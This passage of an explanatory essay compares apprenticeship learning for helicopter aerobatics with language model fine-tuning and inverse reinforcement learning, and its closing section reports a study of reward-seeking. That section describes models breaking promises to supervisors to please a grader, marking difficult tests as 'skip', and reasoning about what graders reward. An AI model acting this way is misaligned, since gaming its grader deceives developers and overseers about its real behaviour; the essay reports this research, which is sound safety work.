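where $z$ is the intended position and $\delta^k$ the drift. Adding any constant to $z$ and subtracting it from every $\delta^k$ leaves the recordings unchanged. Suppose that at the same moment of a flip, the helicopter is 3 metres east of its starting point in one attempt and 1 metre east in another. Oku may have meant to stay at the start and drifted by 3 metres and 1 metre. Or he may have meant to be 2 metres east and missed by a metre each way.

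Coates and colleagues broke the tie with two assumptions, that drift averages zero and that the pilot's advice is roughly true. To see how much depends on them, suppose that drift is typically 1 metre and that the advice to stay in place is good to within $\sigma$ metres. The most likely intended position then minimises

$$(3-z)^2 + (1-z)^2 + \frac{z^2}{\sigma^2}$$

Without the advice, the answer is 2 metres east. If $\sigma$ is half a metre, it is about 0.67 metres, and if $\sigma$ is 10 centimetres, it is about 4 centimetres. The recordings are the same in all three cases. (The real algorithm estimated such amounts from the data, but the researchers chose the form of the model and its starting values.)

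The flights are consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the team supplied the extra assumptions it requires. Good assumptions happened to be available for helicopter aerobatics. A flip has a name and an accepted standard, so everyone agreed on what Oku was attempting. He could repeat it ten times in an afternoon or so, which exposed the errors that varied between attempts. The laws of motion ruled out many candidate paths, whatever he intended. He could also explain what he had meant to do, then watch and judge the result.

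Few of these aids exist for a goal such as running a company well. People disagree about what counts as running one well, nobody can repeat the attempt under the same conditions, and the expert's errors may be lasting misjudgements rather than small variations around the right approach.

### Language models trained on demonstrations

Language models learn from demonstrations on a far larger scale. In supervised fine-tuning, engineers train a model to reproduce an expert's responses to prompts. This is behavioural cloning applied to words instead of stick movements. *Self-Rewarding PPO* (2025) calls supervised fine-tuning the "de-facto approach" for learning desired behaviour from demonstrations.

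*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that small errors can compound when language models learn from demonstrations, a familiar objection to the method. The comparison with helicopters is only partly right, because a language model chooses from a fixed list of words, for which the theoretical results are more favorable than for continuous commands, and a slightly odd word doesn't push the text off course the way an uncorrected tilt pushes a helicopter.

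Cloning and inverse reinforcement learning are also closer for language models than they were for helicopters. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) shows that, under standard assumptions, fine-tuning on demonstrations is equivalent to a form of inverse reinforcement learning. A short calculation makes this plausible. Assume an expert who favours better words but chooses with some randomness. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of adding word $a$ to text $s$, the standard theory gives

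$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

where $r$ is the reward, $s'$ is the text with the new word, and $V$ is the value of a text so far. The last two terms are potential-based shaping, the kind of bonus that leaves the best behaviour unchanged. The log-probabilities of a fine-tuned model can therefore serve as a reward function.

But this reward favours whatever the experts usually did, even when it is wrong. If they misspell a word 5% of the time, the correct spelling earns more, so a model that maximises the reward will always spell it correctly, but if they misspell it 60% of the time, the model will always get it wrong. Oku's recordings had the same limit, but Stanford could correct some of his consistent errors using Oku's advice and the laws of motion, and the formula for words has no equivalent of either.

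Some researchers infer an explicit reward from demonstrations instead. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) describes a method that learns a reward and a model together, and reports better results than fine-tuning on the same data. One practical motive, according to the survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), is that the usual alternative, people's choices between pairs of answers, is noisy and expensive to collect.

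The modern method closest to the 2004 algorithm comes from Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. They described each answer with eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length. They then trained a simple classifier with 44 weights to separate the expert's answers from the model's, using the features, their squares and their products. The classifier's score became the reward. As the model improved, they refitted the classifier to its recent answers, just as Eva faces each new controller from Arthur.

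Researchers tested the method on a small model with 4,000 demonstrations written for adult and child readers. Another language model compared each result with the original model's answers.

| Training | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| Inferred reward only | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then the inferred reward | 85.8% |

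Maximising the two obvious qualities made the fine-tuned model worse, but matching the expert's balance of all eight features improved it. Abbeel and Ng had hoped for this when they stopped setting the weights of a driving reward by hand. People still choose the features, as they did at Stanford. Although the paper's title suggests a human expert, Wiliński and colleagues used demonstrations written by GPT-5.1, so any mistakes GPT-5.1 makes consistently are part of the standard the fine-tuned model is matched to.

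### Models that respond to the grader

After fine-tuning, developers usually train language models further with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores each answer. A model may then learn to produce what the grader rewards instead of what its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking and defines it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.

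Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In one test that separated the two, a user asked for a random odd number while a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

Højmark and colleagues measured the tendency by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. They then gave both copies a task that could be finished only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. They used an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive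 Belief Updates* (2026), gives the results.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the training run. On 14 coding tests, the late version also followed the grader's preferences more than the early one did, while its responses to other authorities changed little. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they tested. These versions of o3 were not the product that OpenAI released.

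Højmark and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by changing only the text it was given about its grader. The helicopters had no equivalent. In the airshows, the computer used the reward function during flight to recalculate the controller at every step, but that function was a fixed formula supplied by the engineers, and the program could not represent what a grader might prefer apart from it. To get different behaviour, the engineers had to change the reward, the target or the dynamics model and compute a new controller.

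A language model can exploit a badly written reward without representing anything about who wrote it, as the simulated bicycle did when it circled near its start. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult software tests as "skip". A better reward fixes this kind of mistake, but it may not fix reward-seeking, since a model that tracks the grader will also earn full marks from a good grader.

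People can also learn more by asking a pilot about his behavior than by asking a language model. When the Stanford team couldn't tell whether Oku had meant to drift, they could ask him, and he had good reason to answer truthfully. A language model's answer comes from the same training whose effects are in doubt. In one of the tests, a model wrote that it should side with the user because graders would reward that choice.
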